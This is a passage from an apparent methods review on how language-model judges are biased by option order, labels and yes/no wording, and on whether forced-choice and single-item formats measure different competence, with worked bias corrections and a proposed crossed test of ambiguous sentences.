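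A plausible explanation for both results is that seeing a second answer leads a judge to give more weight to the most visible difference between the two. When two programs solve a problem differently, that difference is often the error. In the misleading pairs, the answer that breaks the instruction has the more obvious attractions. Hsee's buyers similarly gave more weight to a dictionary's size, which is hard to judge alone, when they saw both dictionaries, and they valued the larger one more. But no study here varied how visible the relevant difference was while keeping everything else the same, so the explanation is untested.

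Two readings may differ visibly in the wording of their paraphrases. A tester could make the wrong reading sound more confident, for example by changing "John and Anna are married to each other" to "John and Anna are, without any doubt, married to each other", and run both formats again. If the model's forced choices change and its separate scores do not, seeing both readings together may have made the model more sensitive to tone. To rule out rounding, the tester should also compare the probabilities behind the separate scores, which could shift without changing the whole number that the model reports.

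## Option order, option labels and the tendency to say yes

A model's preference for a position in the list, a label, or the word "Yes" or "No" can distort its answers. A tester can measure this bias by asking the question again with the irrelevant feature reversed, and can often use the two answers to cancel it.

### What a preference for the first option costs

In the standard signal detection model, a judge picks whichever option has more evidence. A position bias adds a constant b in favour of the first option, so the judge picks it when

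x₁ − x₂ + b > 0,

where x₁ and x₂ are the evidence for the first and second options. A negative b favours the second option. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)*, took a similar approach to human vision and estimated sensitivity and decision bias together.

The accuracy of a biased judge is Φ((d′ + b)/√2) when the correct reading comes first and Φ((d′ − b)/√2) when it comes second. For d′ = 1, different biases give these results:

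| b | Correct reading first | Correct reading second | Mean of both orders | Right in both orders | Evidence added over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 50.0% | 71.1% | 50.0% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 24.0% | 61.1% | 24.0% | 76.0% |

With b = 1, accuracy differs by 42 points between the two orders, which shows the bias. Averaging the two accuracies gives both positions equal weight, but the mean of 71.1% is still 4.9 points below the score of an unbiased judge with the same information.

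Adding up the evidence from both orders before choosing recovers those points. Let D be the evidence for the correct reading minus the evidence for the incorrect one, and let b be the bias toward whichever reading comes first. The correct reading has an advantage of D + b when it comes first and D − b when it comes second. These add up to 2D, so the bias cancels. This works if the bias is constant and the evidence for each reading is the same in both orders.

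The fifth column shows what *consistent accuracy* would be, which *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) defines as the share of pairs in which the judge identifies the better answer in both orders. Guessing independently in each order scores 25%, as on the strict pair score. A judge that always picks the first option scores 0%, so consistent accuracy penalises position bias heavily. The judge with b = 1 gives the same answer in both orders for 57.9% of pairs and is right in 86% of those. In the other 42.1%, it picks the first option both times, so its verdicts cancel out, but adding up the evidence from both orders would still find the correct reading in 62% of them.

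Counting one vote per order loses this information. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, a 2026 study of how verdicts vary across prompts, lowering the temperature produced more ties when one model's votes were balanced across orders. Changing only the rule for ties shifted the estimated effect of temperature on accuracy by 9.84 percentage points.

### Places and labels

Swapping two readings usually changes both their places and their labels, because the first option is always "1" or "A". To separate the two preferences, a tester can also swap the labels and run all four combinations. Let p be the preference for first place and l the preference for the label "1":

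| Correct reading's place | Correct reading's label | Its total advantage |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | D + p + l |
| First | 2 | D + p − l |
| Second | 1 | D − p + l |
| Second | 2 | D − p − l |

D is the average of the four rows. The value p is half the difference between the average of the first-place rows and the average of the second-place rows, and l is calculated the same way from the labels. An ordinary swap uses only the first and last rows, so it measures p + l. If a model tends to choose the first option but tends to avoid the label "1", the two biases can cancel out, and the swap will then show no bias.

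*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) measures the effect of labels by showing a judge the same pair labelled A/B in one prompt and 1/2 in another. If the judge's two answers disagree, the choice of labels matters. But "A" and "1" both come first in the usual order, so a judge that always prefers the earlier label would pass this test.

The first detailed studies of these biases used multiple-choice questions. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) looked for the option orders that most raised and most lowered the accuracy of GPT-4 and InstructGPT. On a commonsense benchmark, GPT-4 got 84.3% right with the original order, 94.6% with the most favourable orders and 71.7% with the least favourable. The researchers used the correct answers to find these orders, so the range measures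 how far accuracy can move, not how strongly GPT-4 preferred any one position. Random changes in its answers would also widen the range.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggested that order matters when a model is unsure which of its top options is right. This fits the bias model above, in which a bias of size b can change the choice only when the evidence for the two options differs by less than b. They also asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models answered yes for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions. This is weaker evidence for their suggestion, because a yes-bias could produce the same answers.

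Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models and tried to separate the effect of an option's label from that of its position. Moving every correct answer to A raised Llama-30B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 53.1% to 68.2%, while moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. The researchers then shuffled the labels, so that the option marked "B" might come first, or removed them. They grouped questions by the label of the correct answer and measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the bias was 5.5 points with ordinary labels, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 without labels.

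Zheng and colleagues concluded that a preference for labels was the main cause of the bias. The small change after shuffling supports this, since a preference for places alone would no longer favour any one label. The result without labels is harder to interpret, because GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out the whole option instead of a letter. Some models also kept a clear preference for certain places. In two Llama 2 models, the bias was slightly higher without labels on two benchmarks, perhaps because the preferences for places and labels had partly cancelled each other out.

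### Correcting the choice

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction called PriDe. It assumes that the probability a model gives to a label is proportional to its general preference for that label, multiplied by its belief in the option attached to it:

P(label i) ∝ P_prior(label i) × P_content(option at i).

PriDe runs a small sample of questions with the options in several orders. Every option appears under every label equally often, so averaging the log-probabilities of each label leaves only the model's general preference for that label. The tester then divides the probabilities on the remaining questions by this preference. The method doesn't require an answer key, and it adds little computation because the model answers most questions only once. The estimate combines the effects of label and position, which is enough for a tester who only wants to remove them.

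With two readings, the calculation is short. Suppose a model gives the label "1" a probability of 0.90 when "John and Anna are both married" comes first, and 0.70 when "John and Anna are married to each other" comes first. It picks "1" both times. The log-odds of "1" are 2.20 and 0.85:

- Bias: (2.20 + 0.85)/2 = 1.52
- Evidence for "both married": (2.20 − 0.85)/2 = 0.67

The corrected probability of "both married" is about 0.66. Averaging the two original probabilities, 0.90 and 0.30, gives 0.60. With two options, both methods always give the same option the higher probability.

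Some providers don't reveal these probabilities. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Zheng and colleagues estimated them by sampling 100 answers. This works less well if the model gives one answer so often that the alternative rarely or never appears in the sample.

Another approach is to remove the distinguishing labels. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, marked every option with the same dash and asked models to write out their chosen answer in full. A separate program then matched each written answer to the nearest option. Across 13 open models and several benchmarks, this reduced the variance in accuracy between option orders about threefold, with only a small drop in average accuracy. A tester still needs to swap the order, because an option's position can still affect the choice.

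Nowak and colleagues also found a bias from worked examples in the prompt. They made questions and answers out of random words and chose a "correct" option at random, so a model should have scored about 25%. Some models scored over 95% when the prompt began with five examples whose correct answers were in the same position as the question's. GPT-OSS's reasoning mentioned the examples. Dashes and full-text answers lowered the models' median accuracy by 12.5 to 52 points. A test of readings that includes examples should therefore put the correct reading first in half of them, in no obvious pattern.

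### Order effects in newer models

Order affects some newer models much more than others. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 model judges compare chatbot answers in both orders. They measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of choices that went to the first answer. The judge with d′ = 1 and b = 1 would have a position bias of 0.21.

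Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest bias, 0.002, and the small model Qwen 3 8B the highest, 0.192. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.038, GPT-5.4 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 0.094. Newer or larger models were therefore not always less biased. The researchers turned off built-in reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, and these models might be less biased when they reason.

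Repeating the same prompt does not reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Qwen 3 8B had the most consistent verdicts across repeated runs, with a reliability of 0.992, but also the largest position bias.

Order effects can also cancel out in the average share of first choices, because a judge may favour first place for some pairs and second place for others. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, counted the two cases separately. Four judges compared summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, with each summary about a tenth as long as its article. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which a judge picked the same place in both orders, and so preferred a different summary each time.

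| Judge | Article before summaries: first place twice | Article before summaries: second place twice | Article after summaries: first place twice | Article after summaries: second place twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

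With the article after the summaries, GPT-OSS-120B chose the first summary 49.5% of the time, so it had almost no overall preference for either position, but it changed its preferred summary in almost 24% of pairs. Some of these changes may be random, since it can give different answers to the same prompt.

If the bias were constant and the evidence stayed the same, a judge's reversals would all go in one direction. DeepSeek-V3.1 comes close to this when the article is first. Most of the other results show many reversals in both directions, so adding up the evidence from both orders might not remove all the order effects.

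In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge more often favoured the summary next to the article. A model might therefore favour the first reading when the text comes before both readings, and the second when the text comes last. No one has tested whether this happens with readings, but the possibility is a reason to estimate the bias with the same layout as the main test.

Zarei and colleagues also let the judges answer "Equal". This reduced outright reversals in seven of eight cases, but the judges often chose a summary in one order and "Equal" in the other. When those changes are counted too, disagreement between orders rose in six of the eight cases. DeepSeek-V3.1 used "Equal" for only one of 1,200 pairs when the article came first, yet its reversals rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, so offering a third answer had changed its choices between the other two.

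The verdicts were more consistent when the judges assessed the summaries on four criteria, wrote an analysis before comparing them, and could answer "Equal". Disagreement fell by 44% to 65% compared with judging the same criteria without the analysis or the third answer. However, the judges answered "Equal" in both orders for more than half of the comparisons, and consistently picked a winner in only 9% to 29%. Without human judgements of the same summaries, it isn't clear how many of those ties were correct.

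The direction of the bias can also change with the task. GPT-4o-mini usually favoured the second summary in Zarei and colleagues' study, but Yagubyan reports that it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 general tasks. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) found that Qwen3-32B judged newly written code more accurately when the correct program came first, but judged repairs more accurately when it came second.

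Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 0.041 when judging chatbot answers in Norman and colleagues' study. But *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the same model strongly preferred the second option when comparing summaries. In the 908 comparisons where order affected the result, the model chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first only once. A tester therefore can't rely on a bias estimate from another task, even for the same model.

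Small judges can be very sensitive to order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that Llama3-8B-Instruct gave incompatible verdicts on 76.2% of answer pairs when their order was swapped, compared with 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A model guessing with no preference for either position would give incompatible verdicts at most two-thirds of the time, even with ties allowed, so Llama's choices must have depended systematically on position or label.

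Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested whether written reasoning reduces position bias. They put the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D. The table gives the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst accuracy across the four positions.

| Model | English, direct answer | English, step-by-step reasoning | Chinese, step-by-step reasoning |
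|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference for most models in English, but GPT-5.2 still had a 20.8-point difference in Chinese. Li and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3.2 was less sensitive to position with its built-in reasoning turned on, and concluded that models with built-in reasoning are nearly immune to position bias. That conclusion rests on only two models, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4, had little bias left to remove. The labels and positions of the options always changed together in these tests, so the results don't show which mattered.

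### Yes-bias, no-bias and reversed questions

In an absolute judgement, a tester can reverse the question, since there is no second reading to swap. The model answers "Is the interpretation correct?" and then "Is the interpretation wrong?" Let e be how far the evidence exceeds the model's standard for accepting a reading, and w the model's preference for the word "Yes". The log-odds of "Yes" are then e + w for the first question and −e + w for the second, so half their sum is w and half their difference is e.

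For example, a model gives contradictory answers if its probability of "Yes" is 0.80 for the first question and 0.60 for the second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so w is 0.90 and e is 0.49. Without the preference for "Yes", the model would still accept the reading, with a probability of 0.62.

This calculation removes the preference for a word but leaves the criterion in e, so the tester may still need a different cut-off. It also assumes that the model understands both questions equally well. A model that overlooks the word "wrong" will appear biased towards whichever answer it gives, "Yes" or "No".

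Dentella and colleagues found that language models had a strong bias towards "yes" when judging grammaticality. In Dong and colleagues' study of tool use, several models were biased towards "No", even after the researchers reversed the question.

People tend to agree with statements in surveys, an effect that one estimate puts at about 10%. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared several wordings of the same question by having five models classify legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral wording offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other wordings asked whether the clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was.

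Braun concludes that the models had the opposite bias in English, towards "no" regardless of its meaning. GPT-4o, for instance, answered "no" to 63% of the yes/no questions but chose the equivalent second option for 37% of the neutral questions. However, the option equivalent to "yes" always came first in the neutral questions, so a preference for the first option could explain the difference without any bias towards "no".

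The reversed questions also suggest a different conclusion. Braun compares the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" question with how often a model chose the second option in the neutral version. But answering "no" means not disagreeing that the clause is valid, which corresponds to the first option. GPT-4o answered "no" to 1,476 of the "disagree" questions, more than the 1,265 times it had chosen the second option but fewer than the 2,129 times it had chosen the first.

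A more direct test compares "agree" with "disagree". If a model's answers never contradict each other, its shares of "yes" for the two questions add up to 100%, so their mean is 50%. Braun's counts for English give these results:

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
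| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

Four of the five models answered "yes" too often to be consistent, while GPT-4o was close to balanced. The mean share of "yes" answers was above 50% for all five models in Polish, but for only two in German. In English, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B said "yes" to most "agree" questions and most "disagree" questions, so they may have overlooked the "dis" in "disagree" rather than preferred the word "yes". The wording strongly affected the answers, but the counts don't support a general bias towards "no".

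An uneven mix of right and wrong answers in a test can also look like a bias in the judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) defines a judge's leniency as the share of its errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. If half the answers are right, a judge that accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones at the same rate has a leniency of 50%. If 90% are right, the same judge has a leniency of 10%, because it has fewer chances to accept a wrong answer. The hit and false-alarm rates avoid this problem because each is calculated from only one kind of item.

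The same study labelled an answer as right or wrong by majority vote whenever at least 90% of its 60 judge designs agreed, and people labelled the rest. If nearly all the judges wrongly accepted an answer, the vote would label it right, so the leniency figures could miss a bias that most of the judges share.

### Order effects in ratings of a single answer

Option order can be a factor in an absolute judgement when the model uses a rating scale, because the prompt often lists what each score means. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open models on 2,816 ratings of chatbot answers, stories and summaries. Each model saw one text at a time and chose a score from 1 to 5.

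The researchers listed the score descriptions in ten orders, such as 1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and 5-4-3-2-1, so that each score appeared twice in every position. A judge that ignored the order would have chosen each position 20% of the time, whatever the quality of the texts. On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last description 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B chose every position close to 20% of the time.

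Two-point scales are the most similar to yes/no questions. Xu and colleagues report the bias on these scales as Cramér's V, which for two options is the difference between the shares of choices that go to each position. The averages ranged from 0.035 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.172 for Gemma-3-27B, so these models chose their favoured position about 52% and 59% of the time, respectively. A question that ends "Respond with either Yes or No" also lists two options in order, so a tester should try "No or Yes" as well.

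Xu and colleagues then compared scores averaged over the ten orders with scores from a single order repeated ten times. The two methods ranked different answers first on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias was probably not the only cause, because the rate was 21% to 38% even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had very little bias. At a temperature of zero, repeating one order gives nearly the same whole-number score each time, so two answers often tie. Averaging over different orders gives finer scores, which can break those ties.

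Changing the order also improved agreement with human ratings, mainly for judges with a strong bias. Random orders worked about as well as the balanced set. For the models that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave. Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Adding a worked example at each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

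When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affected the scores. Moving a criterion to a different place in the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on the five-point scale. A tester who wants separate judgements of whether a reading is possible, natural and complete can avoid this effect by asking about each in its own prompt.

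## What a gap between formats must satisfy to show different competence

Suppose a model picks the right reading in a forced choice but often misjudges the same readings when it sees them one at a time. To conclude that the two formats show different competence, a tester needs an argument like this one:

1. The model does better in one format than in the other.
2. Both formats use the same items and the same standard of correctness.
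3. The scores are on a common scale.
4. Preferences for a position, a label or the word "Yes" do not affect the comparison.
5. The second option gives no clue of its own.
6. Therefore, the model has an ability in one format that it lacks in the other.

The argument applies equally to a model that does better when judging single readings. Any of the five premises can fail, and even if all of them hold, the conclusion is slightly too strong.

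### Chance, items and scale

A small gap may be due to chance. If a model's results in the two formats differ on 30% of 200 items, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 8 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points is weak evidence of different competence. The tester needs more sentences to narrow this margin. Running the same prompts again hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of sentences.

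The two formats can apply different standards of correctness even with the same items, because an absolute judgement can test whether a reading is possible while a forced choice tests which one is preferred. A tester can avoid this by adding a context that allows only one reading and asking about "correctness" in both formats.

The options can also change what a question means. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, found that many multiple-choice questions rely on their options to show how specific the answer should be. Keeping only the questions that had a single right answer and were clear without options removed more than half of them. The same problem arises with readings. If John and Anna's wedding was in June, "John and Anna are both married" is true but leaves out what the writer meant. Putting it beside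 "John and Anna are married to each other" shows how precise the paraphrase should be. The prompt for a single reading should therefore say that a correct interpretation must give the intended meaning, not just something that follows from it.

Putting the two formats on a common scale requires more than giving them the same chance level. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, converted separate True/False verdicts on four options into a score comparable with a four-way choice. A model that accepts k options, including the correct one, scores 1/k. It scores 0 if it accepts only wrong options and 1/4 if it accepts none. With two readings, the same rule gives 1 for accepting only the correct reading, 0 for accepting only the incorrect one, and 1/2 for giving both the same verdict. This is the tie-adjusted accuracy defined earlier, which equals balanced accuracy.

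The conversion gives guessers the same score in both formats, but when the model accepts both readings with different confidence, it can't recover that difference. It also doesn't remove the advantage that the √2 rule predicts for forced choice. It is fairer to compare the forced-choice score with the share of pairs in which the correct reading got the higher value when each reading was shown alone.

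### Biases that survive correction

Swapping the readings and reversing the question cancel a bias only if it is the same for every item. A critic can therefore attribute any remaining gap to bias that varies between items. Testing several wordings and label sets helps to answer this objection, because a gap caused by one word or label should change when that word or label is replaced.

A bias toward one answer can hide nearly all of a model's ability to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, on 1,200 proposed conclusions from logical premises, half of them valid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. But the difference between its scores for YES and NO ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887. Adding one fixed correction,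 fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82%.

Under the standard assumptions, an AUC of 0.887 corresponds to a forced-choice score of about 89%. A tester who compared that with the original 50% would find a gap of 39 points, even though the evidence was identical.

The same experiment shows how a reversed question can mislead. When Villuri and colleagues negated the question, the model answered NO 40 times, and 32 of those answers were for invalid conclusions, where the right answer was now YES. The model seems to have overlooked the negation as well as favoured YES. If so, combining the two wordings would cancel the model's evidence along with its bias. Before combining them, a tester should check that the values for the reversed question rank the items in the opposite order to those for the original.

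Answers in the wrong form can also create a gap. Qwen3-8B wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 answers and scored 84.8%, while the smaller 4B version scored 93.2%. When the researchers allowed only those two words, the 8B model scored 94.3% and the 4B model 92.3%.

### Clues in the second option

The premise about clues is the hardest to satisfy. Presenting two options reveals to the model that one of them is right and which feature of the text matters. The options may also differ in style.

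A forced choice implies that exactly one reading is right, so a model can answer by elimination. Suppose a model recognises the wrong reading in 60% of texts, has no other information and guesses when unsure. In a forced choice it gets those 60% right and half of the rest, for a score of 80%. Judging single readings, it accepts half of the correct ones and rejects 80% of the incorrect ones, for a balanced accuracy of 65%. If it accepted every reading that it did not recognise as wrong, its balanced accuracy would also be 80%. The gap therefore comes from how the model handles uncertainty. Stating in both formats that each text has one correct and one incorrect reading would remove some of the gap.

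The second reading may also direct the model's attention to who is married to whom. A correct choice then shows a real ability, but only to settle an ambiguity someone else has pointed out. A tester can measure how much this helps by adding a hint such as "Pay attention to who is married to whom" to the single-reading prompt, without giving the other reading.

Style is easier to test, because a model that relies on it can succeed without the question or the text. In 2024, Balepur and colleagues gave four models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the letter that was most often correct. Llama 2 got 58.5% on HellaSwag, where that strategy gets about 25%. People wrote the right answers in HellaSwag and a model wrote the wrong ones, so the two probably differed in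 style.

The researchers found little sign that the models had memorised the tests. They then asked for a True/False verdict on each option alone, still without the question. On two of the three benchmarks, the converted scores were lower than when the models saw all the options together. This suggests that the models used relations between options, such as one number being even and the rest odd. However, True/False verdicts often tie, and the researchers did not compare the values behind them, which weakens this evidence.

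Newer models can also often pick the right answer without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on three benchmarks, and all scored well above chance from the options alone. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on school science questions this way. Letting the models reason first raised these options-only scores in only 15 of 36 cases, compared with 25 when the models could see the question.

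The models' written reasoning suggests they didn't always use a superficial clue. Sometimes they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question. On the science benchmark, a model's guess at the question matched the original 83% of the time when it then chose the right answer, and 9% of the time when it chose wrongly. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "car engine" because the other options belonged in a kitchen, but the hidden question was about a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer chose correctly.

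Guessing the missing question would help a model less when the options are readings. A model could easily reconstruct "John and Anna are married" from its two paraphrases, but that would not reveal which one the context supports, so the model could only pick the reading that is more common in general.

### TruthfulQA with two answers

TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, shows how hard it is to remove clues from a two-option test. In the original multiple-choice version, the right answer was often the odd one out. TurnTrout (2025) reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% with the questions hidden. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* with a version that has one right and one wrong answer per question.

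Nearly all models score higher on the new two-option version, and Evans and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra options had given models no clear advantage. But guessing is right 50% of the time with two options and 25% with four, so scores could rise even if the extra options had helped.

With only two answers, neither can be the odd one out, but the right and wrong answers still differ in style. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) predicted the right answer from six features of its wording, such as length, hedging and number of negations. Their classifier never saw the questions, yet it was right 68.9% of the time. Negation was the strongest clue. According to the study's project page, 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones begin with a negation. This difference is partly natural, because the right reply to a misconception is often "No".

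A language model can find more than these six features. When Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to pick the right answer without seeing the question, it scored 83% on the new version. Some of that accuracy may come from knowledge rather than style, since a model can recognise many of the answers as true or false without the question.

Training shows that clues exist, but not that an ordinary model uses them. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the same model answered without seeing the questions and scored 41% after training but 23% with prompting alone. The lower score is still well above the 10% expected from guessing.

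Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the style difference, leaving 476 of 790. The six features hardly separated right from wrong answers in the remaining pairs (AUC 0.528). They also had a language model generate 131 questions whose false answers had the style of true ones, then checked the questions by hand. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7% on these questions after training on the full benchmark and 45.0% after training on the reduced one. The 26.7% score is so far below 50% that it means the classifier trained on the full benchmark had learned to follow the style.

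A clue explains a gap between formats only if it helps more in one of them. A model could use an opening "No" in either format, because the word is there whether the answer appears alone or in a pair. Length may help more in a forced choice, because a model can compare the lengths of two answers but may have no standard for whether a single answer is long. To measure how much clues contribute to a gap, a tester has to hide the text in both formats.

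### Free answers without options

Letting the model answer freely removes any clues in the options. In answer matching, the model under test is given only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then checks whether that answer means the same as a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues compared this method with two others on hard mathematics questions, where software could check Qwen2.5-7B's free answers exactly. They used Scott's π to measure how well each method agreed with the software, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

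| Method | Agreement with the checked free answers (π) |
|---|---|
| Choosing among all the options | 0.26 |
| Judging each option alone, with every verdict right | 0.43 |
| Answer matching by a model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |

The model did better on multiple choice than on free answers. About 85% of the disagreements were questions it got right only when it saw the options. Together with a free-answer accuracy of about 52%, these figures imply that it got roughly 29% of the questions right only in multiple choice and 5% right only when answering freely. Some of the 29% must be lucky guesses. Others may come from testing each option in the equation, which takes skill, but a different skill from finding the answer.

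Judging each option alone gave almost the same overall accuracy as answer matching, about 50% against 52%. But a π of 0.43 means that the two formats gave different results on about 28% of the questions. Two formats can therefore give similar scores even though the model succeeds on different items, so testers should compare results item by item even when there is no overall gap.

The tester could ask the model to write out what "John and Anna are married" means in its context, then compare the answer with the intended reading. This also removes a clue, since absolute judgement suggests a possible meaning by proposing a reading. Chandak and colleagues' results apply only to questions with one right answer, and without a context this one has more than one. The tester would then need a reference list of all the available readings, and a model that wrote only one of them might still accept the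 others.

### Having information and using it

A gap that passes every check may still come from information that the model has in both formats but uses in only one. To separate having information from using it, Laubrock asked models whether German texts were written by people or by AI, and also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes had a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper texts and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were mostly close to chance, and some were far below it, with d′ as low as −1.30 for Qwen3-8B on newspaper texts.

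At a d′ of −1.30, a randomly chosen AI text has higher odds of "AI" than a randomly chosen human text only 18% of the time. A shifted criterion can't cause this, because it doesn't change which texts have the higher odds. Comparison scoring wouldn't help, since it would pick the wrong text 82% of the time.

Laubrock's pilot study with commercial models shows both kinds of failure. Four models judged chat messages, and each called at most 16% of the AI-written ones "AI". Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings still ranked the messages well above chance, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt, so a strict criterion explains much of its poor result. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings had a below-chance AUC, between 0.20 and 0.34, which no criterion can explain.

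Classifiers based on word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, so the information the probes found consisted largely of ordinary differences in vocabulary and style. It does not necessarily amount to a correct judgement that the models failed to report. These differences vary between kinds of text: a probe trained on the newspaper texts ranked the chat messages in the wrong order, with a median d′ of −0.46. A model that applied the same criteria for AI writing to every text could therefore be right about news and wrong about chats.

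A training experiment supports this explanation. Laubrock trained the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled judgements of news texts. The labelled examples raised the d′ of its answers on the newspaper texts from −0.06 to 2.18, but lowered it on the chats from 0.04 to −0.58. Probes could still identify who wrote the chats about as well as before training (d′ of 1.32, compared with 1.42), so the model had nearly the same information about the chats but used it worse.

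Training can also fix this kind of failure. For statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes separated true from false perfectly in the base version of Apertus, while its answers had a d′ of −0.88. After further training, its answers also separated them perfectly.

A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information, so Laubrock also swapped internal activations between versions of the same model. From the middle layers onward, swapping activations at the positions after the text largely transferred the change in answers, while swapping those at the text itself had little effect on judgements of authorship. This is better evidence that training changed how the models used the information, but the evidence on authorship comes from only two models, and all the probed models had 12 billion parameters or fewer.

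A model can also fail to use information in a forced choice. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested whether a model can identify who is meant to leave in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave" (John) and "John told Mary to leave" (Mary). When Qwen3-14B chose between two paraphrases, it was right for only 58.3% of sentences like the first, where the name nearest to "to leave" is the wrong one, and 95.8% of sentences like the second. Probes scored 100% on both kinds. The test had only 24 sentences of each kind, and the probe scores are the best from many layers, which inflates them.

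The share of a failure that comes from the decision rule varies between models. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) measured this for speech models. On CREMA-D, a set of recordings of acted emotions, fitting a better decision rule to Qwen2-Audio's scores for the options raised accuracy by 19.7 points, and a probe added another 6.0. For Phi-4-MM, the better rule added 7.5 points and the probe 36.8.

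Laubrock compares this to the distinction in memory research between available and accessible information. A person may have stored a name but be unable to recall it without a cue. Similarly, a second reading may give the model access to information it already had. The five premises therefore support only the conclusion that the model uses information in one format that it does not use in the other. If competence means what a system can do under ideal conditions, as Millière and Rathkopf define it, the model may have the same competence in both formats but show it only in the better one. None of Laubrock's models judged two texts side by side, so it is unknown whether a forced choice would have improved their answers.

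### A crossed test of 200 ambiguous sentences

No published study has checked all these premises for readings. A test could check them with 200 ambiguous sentences, each in a short context that makes only one reading correct. The more common reading should be correct in half of them. Every prompt would state that the sentence has one correct and one incorrect reading.

| Readings shown | Question | Prompts |
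|---|---|---|
| One | Is this interpretation correct? | 400 |
| One | Is this interpretation wrong? | 400 |
| Both, in each order | Which interpretation is correct? | 400 |
| Both, in each order | Which interpretation is wrong? | 400 |

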